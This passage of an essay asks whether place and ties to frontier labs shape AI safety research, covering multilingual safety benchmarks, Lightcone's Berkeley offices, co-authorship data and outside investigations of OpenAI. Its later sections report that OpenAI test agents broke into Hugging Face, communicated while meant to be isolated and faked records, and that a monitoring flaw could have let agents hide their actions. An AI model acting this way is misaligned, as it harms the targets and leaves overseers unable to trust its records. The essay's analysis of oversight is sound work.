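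The benchmark draws on questions by 155 African experts, including doctors, teachers, lawyers and religious leaders. They wrote 8,091 questions for *Amplify Initiative* (2025), a project by Google Research, Makerere University in Uganda and local researchers in other African countries, but didn't work on UbuntuGuard itself. The project lists experts in Ghana, Kenya, Malawi, Nigeria and Uganda, while Abdullahi and colleagues also list South Africa. For UbuntuGuard, language models turned some of the English questions into rules and conversations, which software then translated. Four native speakers checked 20 examples each to decide which translations were good enough to keep.

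The scores below are F1 scores out of 100, which fall when a model misses a violation or flags an acceptable answer.

| Model | All in English | All in an African language |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 98.4 | 80.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98.5 | 76.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.2 | 69.7 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 120B (guard) | 95.1 | 52.0 |
| Llama Guard 3 (guard) | 50.2 | 37.6 |

The English conversations also came from the African experts' questions, and the first four models in the table judged them almost perfectly. Most of these models' difficulty in African languages must therefore come from the language or the translation, not from unfamiliarity with African situations. But the models were given the rules, so the test can't show whether they would have recognised a local harm that no rule mentioned.

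### Whether it was really a blind spot

Researchers seem to have overlooked the language gap, rather than known about it and reasonably put other work first. Yong, Ermis and colleagues (2025) reviewed nearly 300 papers in *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* and found that the gap between research on English and on other languages was growing. About half of the papers that studied only English never named the language. Researchers who had deliberately chosen English would probably have mentioned it, so the omission suggests the kind of background assumption Longino described.

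Safety benchmarks also cover languages unevenly. Mustafa and Wu (2026), in *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World*, examined 27 safety benchmarks, most of them multilingual, and found that only 7 focused on low-resource languages. Nine of the ten general-ability benchmarks in the paper did, but Mustafa and Wu included those as examples of method, so they may not be typical. Low-resource languages can be widely spoken. Bengali, which usually counts as one, has about 230 million native speakers.

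The problem also occurs in languages with plenty of text. *Taiwan Safety Benchmark and Breeze Guard* (2026) argues that a model needs knowledge of Taiwan from its original training to detect unsafe content in Taiwanese Mandarin, and that later training on translated examples can't replace that knowledge.

The omission has probably exposed people to harm. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026), a review of 50 studies, cites examples of a model whose answers in Hausa presented toxic local products as safe for people. Weak safeguards in one language can also endanger people who don't speak it, because anyone with translation software can use that language to ask for help with a crime.

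### Harms that a test leaves out

Gaikwad's main argument goes beyond language. Other researchers had found that automated red-teaming discovers more failures than people do, and more cheaply, and some concluded that human testers were becoming unnecessary. He thinks they confuse searching a list of harms with deciding what should be on it. The people who write a benchmark choose its harms, attacks and settings based on what they know, so searching the list more thoroughly won't reveal what they left out. He thinks finding a missing harm usually takes someone familiar with a place where it occurs.

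He draws on two earlier examples. For about two decades, academic cryptographers judged a system mainly by whether anyone could break its mathematics. In 1993, Ross Anderson surveyed cash machine fraud and found that almost none of it involved breaking the mathematics. Most of it exploited badly built or installed systems, or the habits of bank staff. Researchers later showed that they could recover a secret key by timing a device's calculations or measuring its power use.

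The other example is the pulse oximeter, a device that estimates the oxygen in a patient's blood. Manufacturers had calibrated it mostly on light-skinned people. In 2020, Michael Sjoding and colleagues reported that it missed dangerously low oxygen nearly three times as often in Black patients as in white ones. Gaikwad compares this with the American drug regulator's decision to exclude women who could become pregnant from most early drug trials between 1977 and 1993. In both cases, the tests worked for the people included but could not reveal problems that affected everyone else.

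These examples support bringing in outsiders, but not necessarily from far away. Gaikwad himself says the new attacks on cryptography came from people with different backgrounds, which sounds more like an argument for variety of method than for variety of location. The Black patients often lived in the same cities as the white ones. Another team had described the oximeter problem in 2005, so the main failure was that nobody acted on it. The drug regulator itself reversed the rule on women, which doesn't fit well with Gaikwad's claim that outsiders provided the solution every time.

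Gaikwad's own experiment doesn't test the argument either. He used HarmBench's list of harms unchanged, so he could find those harms in neglected languages but not harms the list left out. The test took about two hours on a laptop, and an engineer in Berkeley with no knowledge of India could have run it. Gaikwad presents the low cost as an advantage because it allows people outside well-funded labs to contribute.

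### What would prove Gaikwad wrong

Gaikwad names three results that would count against him:

- An automated attacker that starts from an English-centred list finds harms specific to non-Western settings as often as local testers do.
- The harms that English benchmarks miss turn out to be spread randomly over languages and legal systems.
- Systems for reporting AI incidents show no bias by language or access, and deal with harms in other languages as quickly as harms in English.

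No one has directly tested the first yet, though *AfriGuard* provides a hint. Azime and colleagues had Grok 3, an American model, write the harmful situations for each country, and native speakers then judged whether these were realistic. This suggests that a model can supply a lot of local detail. But the model didn't discover the missing types of harm by itself. The team had already widened the list with help from two experts on AI governance in Africa, and they told the model which country and type of harm to write about.

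Gaikwad's experiment is relevant to the second, and its results fit his prediction for languages, though he didn't compare legal systems. He also cites a study that found up to 195% more safety failures in other languages than in English. That figure compares long conversations in other languages with single questions in English, so conversation length may explain some of the difference.

The third matters because companies can fix problems after release, whoever wrote the original tests. Gaikwad accepts that this has probably helped, but he worries that incident databases, which collect reports of real failures, rely mostly on English-language news. So a farmer harmed by bad advice in Hausa may never appear in one. He cites research by Mowafak Allaham and colleagues for this, but he doesn't say how large the bias is or how much it delays repairs. GPT-5.6 Luna's results suggest that at least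 one company learned about the language problem anyway, perhaps from academic papers.

### Where the researchers worked

Most of the evidence of these gaps comes from outside the hubs, as we would expect if people had to live elsewhere to notice them, but much of it comes from universities in North America and Europe.

| Source | Where the authors worked | Where the local knowledge came from |
|---|---|---|
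| Gaikwad | Bengaluru | Translation software |
| Yong and colleagues | Brown University and Cohere Labs | Published papers |
| Abdullahi and colleagues | Mainly universities in the US and Germany | Experts in Africa and four native speakers |
| Akinode and colleagues | Montreal and Microsoft | Writers in Nigeria and native-speaking translators |
| Azime and colleagues | Germany, several African countries and elsewhere | Native speakers of each language |
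| Lemofouet and colleagues | Cameroon, Nigeria, South Africa, Europe and the US | Published papers |

Only a couple of these authors list London institutions, and none lists one in the Bay Area, so critics can fairly say the hubs didn't lead this work. But many of the authors lived in rich countries with large AI industries. Several people behind *AfriGuard* work at European universities and belong to Masakhane, a network of researchers on African languages. Knowing the languages and their speakers probably mattered more for them than living in Africa. A lab in San Francisco could gain much of that advantage by hiring them.

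People living in Africa still did work that would have been very hard to do elsewhere. They wrote questions from professional experience, corrected translations, and judged whether a situation was believable in their own country. An engineer in Berkeley could easily have discovered that a model was less careful in Swahili, but she would have been very unlikely to notice a dangerous product recommendation in Hausa, because she would need to understand the answer and know the product.

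The authors' addresses may also understate what people in other places had already noticed. Korir was building an AI research lab in Nairobi when he wrote *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research*, a response named after the survey by Yong and colleagues. He said the survey had made clear something he had been grappling with in his own work. *Culture is Everywhere* (Oh, Cha and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers outside the English-speaking world often have to use English benchmarks to get attention. If so, some of them may have seen the problem early but lacked the money, computing power or audience to publish on it. Adding researchers in more places would then achieve little unless funders and reviewers also let them choose their own questions.

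Where researchers work can also influence which gaps they look for. *Towards Safe Multilingual Frontier AI* tested five models in the 24 official languages of the European Union and proposed that the EU make such tests compulsory. A team in Nairobi would probably have chosen different languages.

### Harms particular to India and Africa

The caste example that Casper and colleagues use comes from research on fair AI, including a 2021 paper by Nithya Sambasivan and colleagues. A bias test that ignores caste is a problem if an Indian bank or employer relies on it, but this is a criticism of fairness research. Showing that AI safety researchers made the same mistake would require an example from their own work, such as a safety test that a company used in India and that missed caste abuse.

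Gaikwad cites a controlled study of 118 people in India and the United States, which found that AI writing assistants pushed people towards Western styles and helped the Americans more. This is a real difference in how well a product works, but whether it belongs in AI safety depends on how broadly one defines the field.

Samuel Segun, of the University of Cape Town, and colleagues make the African case in *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (2025). Segun also co-wrote *AfriGuard*, which took some of its types of harm from his policy work. Azime and colleagues wanted to cover situations including ethnic tension, local political grievances, and poor access to schools and healthcare.

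They then asked models to say which of ten types of harm each request involved. No model scored above 60 out of 100, and many did worst on types that African policy papers emphasise. This is weak evidence of a specifically African blind spot, because the models scored badly in English too. Many requests also fit several types, and the human annotators had to pick the most obvious one, so the overlap alone could explain a low score.

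### Weak institutions and the race with China

Some critics think researchers in the hubs take working institutions for granted. A law that requires companies to report dangerous failures does little in a country where the regulator has no engineers, or where officials would rather hide the report. *Amplify Initiative* lists weak regulation and undemocratic practices among the reasons AI may be riskier in parts of Africa. Someone who has worked in a badly funded ministry may well think of these problems sooner than someone who has always lived in California.

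The claim is plausible but untested. To prove a blind spot, a critic would need to find an influential safety proposal that depended on capable institutions, and show that its authors hadn't realised this. Many proposals deal with a few companies in the United States, Britain and China, and their authors may have left out weaker states on purpose.

Critics also object that people in the hubs treat AI as a race between the United States and China. This could be a serious mistake, since a government that believes it is in a race has a reason to cut back on safety. But people who know about the alternatives and still expect a race don't have a blind spot, even if they turn out to be wrong. Moving wouldn't necessarily change their minds either, since a strategist in Beijing may expect a race for the same reasons as one in Washington. The most useful addition might be people in countries such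 as Brazil or Indonesia, who have more reason to ask what other countries could do. Nobody has shown yet that their forecasts would be more accurate.

### Omissions and priorities

One way to tell an omission from a difference in priorities is to point it out and see how people respond. A developer who learns that her model recommends a poisonous product in Hausa will want to fix it, whatever her politics. A researcher who studies human extinction may already know about caste discrimination and still think extinction deserves her time more, so telling her about it would not correct an oversight.

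Many disputes about harm are of the latter kind. Oh and colleagues cite a study in which English speakers from the United States, Britain, Australia, Singapore and South Africa disagreed considerably about what counted as hate speech. Adding South African raters to an American group would make its judgements more representative, but it would make them more accurate only if the purpose was to predict what South Africans find hateful.

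The clearest epistemic benefit of geographic diversity is that it can reveal what researchers have missed. It can also change their priorities, and there are good moral reasons to give people a say over technology that affects them. But a change in priorities doesn't necessarily correct an error, and critics who count every neglected topic as a blind spot overstate how many errors the field has been shown to make.

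### Whether this affects the theory of loss of control

Many people in the hubs work on loss of control, the danger that a very capable AI system will pursue goals its developers didn't intend and nobody will be able to stop it. They can reply that all the documented gaps are about products. If a system would deceive its developers to avoid being shut down, it would be dangerous in any language, and a better Yoruba benchmark wouldn't change the theory of loss of control.

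This reply is largely right. The basic argument about loss of control doesn't mention language, caste or institutions, and no study in this area claims to have found a mistake in it. Better incident reports wouldn't test it directly, because nobody can report an event that hasn't happened. Casper and colleagues make a similar point with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which flew nine successful missions before it was destroyed on the tenth. Even complete records of the first nine missions from every country would not have included a disaster.

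The argument is less convincing for practical safety work. Developers train a model to behave well in some situations and hope it will behave well in others. The gap between languages is an ordinary, measurable case where it doesn't. *The Language Barrier* (2024) reports that safety training in high-resource languages made a model less harmful, while the same training in low-resource languages produced little or no improvement. Finding out why could help researchers who worry that good behaviour in tests won't carry over to more dangerous settings.

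The gap also affects tools researchers want to use against uncooperative systems. One common idea is to have a trusted model monitor a more capable one and flag suspicious behavior. UbuntuGuard's results suggest that such a monitor could be much less reliable in some languages than in English, which would matter if the monitored system could choose its language. However, UbuntuGuard tested ordinary conversations, not attempts to escape control.

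Standard multilingual tests may also miss subtler failures. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) points out that they mostly check whether a model refuses a request, so they overlook cases where it goes along with a user's dangerous assumption. A natural next step would be to test whether a model is more deceptive in Yoruba than in English. A team in Berkeley could run most of that experiment, but it would need colleagues who know Yoruba well enough to tell a misleading answer from a clumsy one.

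## Is closeness to frontier labs a matter of place?

A researcher who finds a fault in a frontier lab's model may hesitate to publicise it if her friends work there. Critics of the hubs often treat this as a problem of geography, because OpenAI and Anthropic are in San Francisco and Google DeepMind is in London. She might also hold back because a lab employs her, because her funder admires it, or because it could cut off her access to its models. Moving to Nairobi would take her away from her friends but might not change any of these other reasons.

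### Friends, employers and funders

According to Transformer, it would be hard to find a safety researcher in the Bay Area without close friends, colleagues or partners in their own office or at a frontier lab. Careers overlap too. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, has a founder and several researchers who came from frontier labs, and it has hired people from Coefficient Giving and 80,000 Hours. It grew out of the Alignment Research Center, whose founder used to work at OpenAI and is married to a senior AI adviser at Coefficient Giving. Transformer's sources generally thought that people handled these conflicts of interest in good faith. (Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's own main funder, as the article discloses, so the article is itself criticism from someone with a financial tie.)

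Couples and housemates have to live in the same place, but someone can move from a lab to a non-profit to a funder across several countries. Funders can also influence distant researchers through grants. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco, has called the surge of interest in one kind of interpretability research "misguided" and attributed it to Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. If he is right, a team in Singapore that applied for the same grants would have the same incentive to pursue it. Hendrycks works in the same city as Anthropic and still made this criticism.

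Employment can restrict people more directly. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff closely reviewed papers before publication, and that most comments from outside the research team were about how the work would look. He said this influenced which projects people were willing to start. An OpenAI researcher working from Lisbon would presumably face the same review.

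### The shared offices in Berkeley

Some of the most direct testimony that a hub can cloud people's thinking comes from people who ran an office in one. Lightcone opened its shared offices in Berkeley in August 2021 and decided to close them in early 2023. Oliver Habryka and his colleague Ben Pace published their reasons in *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices*. They estimated that 500 to 600 people had used the space. Its tenants included AI Impacts, which ran the surveys of AI researchers.

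Habryka wrote that many people in alignment had found it hard to think clearly in that social environment. Many told him that their thinking improved when they left Berkeley or distanced themselves socially from the core of the community, though he didn't know whether the evidence would support this. People who have moved away have a reason to believe that moving was wise, and nobody counted those who left and did worse work. His account also doesn't separate the effect of leaving the city from that of withdrawing from a social circle, which someone can do without moving.

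He was more worried that the community had helped create the danger it feared. He thought its ideas played a substantial part in the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and that people concerned about AI risk were responsible for much of the progress towards powerful AI. He also found a lot of alignment research suspiciously hard to distinguish from research that makes models more capable. He thought researchers gained credibility by describing their work as both alignment and capabilities research, partly because effective altruists were socially close to leading developers.

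Pace said this affected who got into the offices. Over the last year, he had mostly invited people in good standing with effective altruists, such as those with widely read research or major grants from Open Philanthropy or FTX. Habryka had felt strong pressure to exclude interesting but socially awkward people, and thought giving in to it was probably a terrible mistake.

Readers praised the pair's honesty but didn't all accept their account. In *Where did/does Lightcone get the money to run?*, a discussion of the closure on the Effective Altruism Forum, a former Oxford philosopher objected to the organisers' portrayal of rationalists as the good part of the community. He argued that, by the organisers' own reasoning, the Bay Area rationalists and the Future of Humanity Institute had probably sped up the research they feared. The institute was in Oxford and DeepMind developed in London,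 so the community's influence on the labs can't have depended only on living in Berkeley.

Some of the pressure Habryka described was online. Several influential people had asked him to remove LessWrong posts and comments or to act against the people who wrote them. Some of these posts and comments were about OpenAI's apparent failure to take alignment seriously. The people who complained hadn't posted any counterargument. If he had agreed to remove the posts, readers everywhere, including in Nairobi, would have lost access to them.

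When a reader later asked why Lightcone had closed its old Berkeley offices as possibly harmful and then made Lighthaven, another Berkeley site, a priority, a reply on Lightcone's behalf said that Lighthaven charges most of its users, which makes relationships less "sycophantic". Lighthaven has perhaps 10 to 20 permanent residents, while over 100 people had more or less permanent access to the old offices, and it hosts large events for people from neighbouring communities. Lightcone evidently thought it could fix much of the problem without leaving Berkeley, by changing who paid and who got in. By its own account, Lightcone had relied mostly on Open Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and FTX's Future Fund up to 2022. Jaan Tallinn lent about $16 million for the Lighthaven property.

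### Who writes papers with whom

Social science PhD students at Columbia University mapped co-authorship in 200 safety papers from 2015 to 2025, with 1,815 authors at 363 institutions. In *What holds AI safety together?*, they report that over 95% of the authors belonged to one connected network, but that the frontier labs were fairly insular. If closeness to labs came mainly from living near them, one might expect lab staff to write more papers with their neighbours.

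They linked two institutions if people from both had worked on the same paper. The strength of the link was ln(1 + *a* × *b*), where *a* and *b* are the numbers of authors from each. A paper with five authors from each institution produced a link of about 3.3, while one with nine authors from one and one from the other produced a link of about 2.3. They then ranked institutions by eigenvector centrality, which is high for institutions with strong links to other well-connected institutions. Elite universities ranked highest, although Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind had produced the most papers.

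People who change jobs seem to keep the network connected. Fewer than 10% of authors had more than one affiliation across their papers, but they made up over 60% of the top quarter by betweenness, a measure of how often someone lies on the shortest path between two other authors. Most had moved between sectors in mid-career. Publishing more papers explains part of this result, because an author usually needs at least two papers to show two affiliations, and anyone with several papers is more likely to connect people.

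The students chose the papers by hand, starting from landmark papers and checking against reading lists from sources such as LessWrong and Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI. Readers thought 200 papers was too few, and one pointed out that MATS alone had contributed to about 185. Fellows often list their university as their affiliation even when they did the work at a fellowship, which could make universities look more central than they are. The network also doesn't include location, and it misses ties between people who discuss their work every day but don't publish together. It is therefore better evidence that lab staff mostly write papers with colleagues at their own lab than that they have few outside ties.

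### What companies and universities study

Company researchers and academics also differ somewhat in what they publish. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared papers on generative AI from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities, published from January 2020 to March 2025. Safety and reliability made up 16% of the companies' papers and 12% of the universities'. The companies increasingly concentrated on alignment and testing models before release, while the universities produced almost all the work on ethics and bias.

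Strauss and colleagues also searched titles and abstracts for words related to risks that appear once people use a product. They divided the credit for each paper among its authors' institutions, so a paper with two OpenAI authors out of four counted as half a paper for OpenAI. The percentages here are shares of each group's total output:

| Subject | University papers | Company papers |
|---|---|---|
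| Medicine | 53 (1.5%) | 9 (0.6%) |
| Misinformation | 53 (1.5%) | 8 (0.5%) |
| Finance | 36 (1.0%) | 9 (0.6%) |
| Persuasion, sycophancy and similar behaviour | 16 (0.4%) | 6 (0.4%) |
| Factual and coding errors | 28 (0.8%) | 24 (1.6%) |

Companies published relatively little on medicine and misinformation, but a larger share than universities on factual and coding errors. The counts are small, and a keyword search will miss papers that use other words. Still, commercial interest could plausibly explain the difference, since customers complain about wrong answers and a company has less to gain from publishing evidence that its product spreads misinformation. Published papers may also be a poor guide to what company staff study. Google DeepMind's public output fell steeply between 2023 and 2024, perhaps deliberately.

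The universities include Berkeley and Stanford, which are close to OpenAI and Anthropic. Since the table pools them with universities as far away as New York, it can't show whether academics near the labs choose subjects more like the labs' own. Strauss and colleagues could test this with their existing data by comparing Berkeley and Stanford with MIT and New York University. If the two pairs chose similar subjects, employment would explain the difference between companies and academics much better than place would.

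### Whether distance protects against a sponsor

Medicine has better evidence on how money affects research. In a 2017 review for Cochrane, a network that summarises medical evidence, Andreas Lundh and colleagues found that drug and medical device studies sponsored by the manufacturer had favourable conclusions more often than other studies. Standard checks for bias didn't explain the difference. Some of it could arise because companies pay for trials of products they already expect to work, but the pattern is still a good reason to be careful with research that a lab has paid for.

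The review didn't examine distance, but there is little reason to think distance would help much. A manufacturer on another continent can still choose a weak rival drug for comparison or decide which results to publish. A researcher who rarely meets her sponsor might feel less personal loyalty, but she would still know that the sponsor decides on her next grant.

In at least one AI project, contributors didn't know about the sponsor. Over 60 mathematicians helped write FrontierMath, a test of mathematical ability that the research organisation Epoch AI introduced in November 2024. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that Epoch had agreed not to reveal OpenAI's funding until the company announced its o3 model that December. OpenAI also received many of the problems and solutions, though Epoch kept a separate set for independent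 testing. This doesn't show that the test was biased. But wherever they lived, the mathematicians couldn't allow for a sponsor they didn't know about, and a disclosure rule would have helped them more than distance from OpenAI.

The direction of any bias is harder to predict in AI safety than in medicine. A lab would usually prefer results that show its model is safe, while a charitable funder who fears catastrophe may find alarming results more interesting. A researcher who needs the goodwill of both could face pressure in both directions.

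Suppose a researcher in Nairobi gets her whole salary from Coefficient Giving, while a tenured professor at Berkeley lives on his university salary and a government grant, and sees friends at OpenAI every week. He may soften a criticism of their work to spare their feelings, but his job doesn't depend on it. She can criticise OpenAI without upsetting friends, but it would be riskier for her to argue that her funder has chosen the wrong priorities. He is therefore probably freer than she is to criticise the funder, though she may be freer to criticise the lab. If the main worry is dependence on a few funders, the field would gain more from a second professor like him than from a second grantee abroad.

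Either of them could still lose access to information. Strauss and colleagues write that companies usually restrict what academic partners can see and require them to get approval before publishing. Only the companies have full records of how people use their models and what goes wrong. An academic in Berkeley has no more right to those records than one in Nairobi, though the Berkeley academic may be more likely to know someone who can explain what to ask for.

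### What insiders let investigators see

The argument for close ties is that critics need access to what they are assessing. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI invited three outsiders to study the agents' behaviour: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), describes their findings and the terms they worked under.

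They saw about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' unedited reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They found that roughly 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had been communicating, that about 700 had joined the attack, and that some had learned to fake parts of their records. A critic with only OpenAI's public statements could hardly have worked this out.

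But OpenAI limited what the three could investigate. They could answer only seven agreed questions, and they couldn't assess OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the security breach or the quality of the company's own inquiry. They also couldn't run the model behind about 95% of the agents in the attack, and OpenAI said its own researchers didn't have access to it either. METR had recently argued that investigators should be able to run the models involved and analyse training data, as The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports. There was so much material that the three had to rely on AI agents for much of the analysis. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack, and Wijk and colleagues warned that it tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reviewing.

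OpenAI didn't pay Wijk and colleagues, but it gave them about $400,000 worth of free use of its models. It could also remove any non-public information from the report, apart from the general terms of the investigation. They state that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

A footnote in their report gives unusually direct evidence of how such ties affect critics. METR depends on good working relationships with companies, and the investigators knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again. They acknowledge that these concerns affected some judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, though they stand by their main conclusions. An organisation in Nairobi that hoped to be invited back would have the same concerns.

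Some readers concluded that the report wasn't independent at all. In the LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, one argued that future access depended entirely on OpenAI's goodwill. Another pointed out that OpenAI had invited the investigators back twice when their first visit proved too short. Close ties didn't stop Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, from saying publicly that the investigation had covered only a small part of what happened, and arguably not the most important part, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. The same article quotes Daniel Kokotajlo and Heidy Khlaaf, two critics of OpenAI who used to work there, which suggests that changing jobs can produce informed critics as well as loyalty.

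Place did matter in one practical way, because the investigators could read the logs only in OpenAI's San Francisco offices. They reached an agreement with the company on 29 July and began work that evening, planning to stay two days. Someone flying in from Nairobi would have missed much of the visit. With a few weeks' notice, though, they could have arrived in time, and the trip would have cost little compared with the $400,000 of computing.

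### More access on stricter terms

A separate pilot that summer gave METR and Redwood more access but less freedom to publish. Each sent one researcher to examine how OpenAI monitors its agents, with access to internal code, documents and some technical staff. They found a flaw that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received a 61-page account while the public got only a broad summary. This time, the evaluators couldn't independently disclose what OpenAI had removed. OpenAI said it had patched the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators hadn't verified the fixes.

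In November 2026, OpenAI announced longer assessments by METR, Apollo Research and two other organisations. Apollo's team of six will work inside the company for four months. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, quotes terms that let OpenAI request the removal of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI will also choose which staff Apollo can interview. These terms would restrict a team from São Paulo as much as one from Berkeley.

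Anthropic's first choice of evaluator was Accenture, a global consultancy that probably has far fewer friendships with Anthropic's staff than METR does. But Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, and the two companies already run a joint business group, so Accenture would have more to lose from offending Anthropic than the Berkeley professor would from offending his friends. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that a group of evaluators had published an open letter opposing such significant commercial ties.

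A lab that wanted critics with fewer ties of either kind could host a researcher from Nairobi for four months, with a university or a government paying her salary. She would get to know the staff and the systems, then go home to colleagues who don't depend on the lab. How much they could learn from her would depend on what the lab let her repeat.
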